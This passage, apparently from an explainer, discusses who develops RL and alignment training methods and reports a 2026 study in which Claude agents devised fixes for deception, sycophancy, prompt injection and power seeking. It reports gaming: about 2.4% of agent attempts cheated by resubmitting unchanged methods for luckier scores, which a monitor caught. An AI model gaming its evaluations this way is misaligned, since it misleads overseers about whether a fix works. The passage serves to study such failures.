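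Anthropic separates alignment from RL more clearly. It describes its alignment team as a close collaborator of the RL teams, and the RL projects it lists are about infrastructure, environments and performance. Ye and Benton's method for using experts' criticism fits this division, since it came out of a fellowship programme for safety research. However, "fundamental RL research" could include methods that help with alignment, and an advert may leave out some of a team's work.

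The adverts are therefore evidence that some RL teams develop new training methods and have alignment as one of their goals, but not that labs set up these teams mainly to propose alignment methods, let alone ones that need fewer labels.

Saving money on labels may be part of the reason. Anthropic advertises salaries of $500,000 to $850,000 for RL engineers, so eight people at the bottom of the range would cost $4 million a year, enough to pay for eight of the preference-data contracts that Lambert calls small. Even if the team cut label use by 90%, the savings would cover the salaries only if the lab would otherwise spend over $4.4 million a year on labels. A large lab may well spend that much, but a smaller one would do better to try published methods.

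### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard textbook on RL and won the 2024 Turing Award, calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. He says they need "fundamentally new ideas" instead of more tweaks. By that standard, DAPO's wider clipping limit and XPO's exploration bonus are both tweaks. In July 2026, Sutton and Khurram Javed left the AI company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto.

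Sutton's complaint is about when models learn, not about RL itself. Oak Lab wants to build agents that learn continuously from experience while they work, whereas labs now do most of a model's training before release. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026) traces this aim to what Sutton and Javed call the big world hypothesis, that the world is too large for any model to learn everything in advance. Oak Lab says its algorithms don't store or replay data, so they would not reuse batches of rollouts as PPO and GRPO can. Its long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts.

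Sutton has a point that current RL is inefficient, since it gets little information from each attempt, but the same methods have produced large improvements in language models. Oak Lab was just starting in July, so its case rested on argument rather than results. Its approach would also make alignment harder to check, because an agent that keeps learning after release could lose behaviour it showed in safety tests.

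### Automated alignment researchers

People may also propose fewer of the training methods themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents devise training methods for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme.

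Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and used the scores to plan its next attempt. The agents could see one another's results but could not use a stronger model to write training data. Each method was tested on three to five benchmarks. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero.

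For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The reported methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks was important. When agents working on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data, saw scores from only one benchmark, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 12% on another.

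Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, covering seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, though the paper's appendix gives 82% for the winning method.

The comparison strongly favours the agents, because each person submitted a written idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On deception, the best human idea and the winning method both centred on training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. Much of the difference probably comes from repeated testing and refinement, which is still a real advantage because it is cheap. At about $4 an hour per agent, a full run costs at most $960 in model use, plus the GPUs,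 while one eight-hour human proposal cost up to $1,200.

At most about 2% of the 1,601 methods that the agents proposed used RL. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for 56%, preference optimization such as DPO for 28%, and self-distillation for 14%. The winning fix for deception used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers. The winning fix for sycophancy used self-distillation, and the teacher was a copy of the model steered away from sycophancy. For power seeking, 95% of the proposals used preference optimization, so the winner probably did too.

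This doesn't mean that alignment can do without RL. Chen and colleagues attribute the small number of RL methods to the limit of one GPU and 30 minutes, which leaves little time for generating rollouts. They also found that the training method mattered on sycophancy, where agents restricted to supervised fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap. Allowing self-distillation as well raised this to 18.7%, and lifting all restrictions raised it to 26.4%. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

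The fixes had side effects that the study's main check could miss. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check would usually reject a method only if it lowered a score by more than about 11 to 13 points. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), a version of the study on Anthropic's blog, claims that the methods preserve general capability, while the paper says only that they largely preserve it.

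In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet had been working to raise the score on that same audit. The researchers also did not test whether any of the fixes last through extensive RL on other tasks. Labs would need to know this because further RL on coding or computer use could undo a fix.

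Agents can already take over much of the work of proposing and refining methods for problems with good tests. In a comparison of 30 runs that started from a human idea and 30 that did not, the human idea did not improve the agents' results. OpenAI is preparing for the same change with a team that builds systems to speed up and eventually carry out research, according to its *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*.

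People would still have to build the tests and check the results. About 2.4% of the agents' attempts involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts with an automated monitor, and none became a reported fix. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about honest mistakes. Much alignment research has no clear measure of success, and they argue that automated work on it could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A lab could then be wrongly confident that it had aligned a model.
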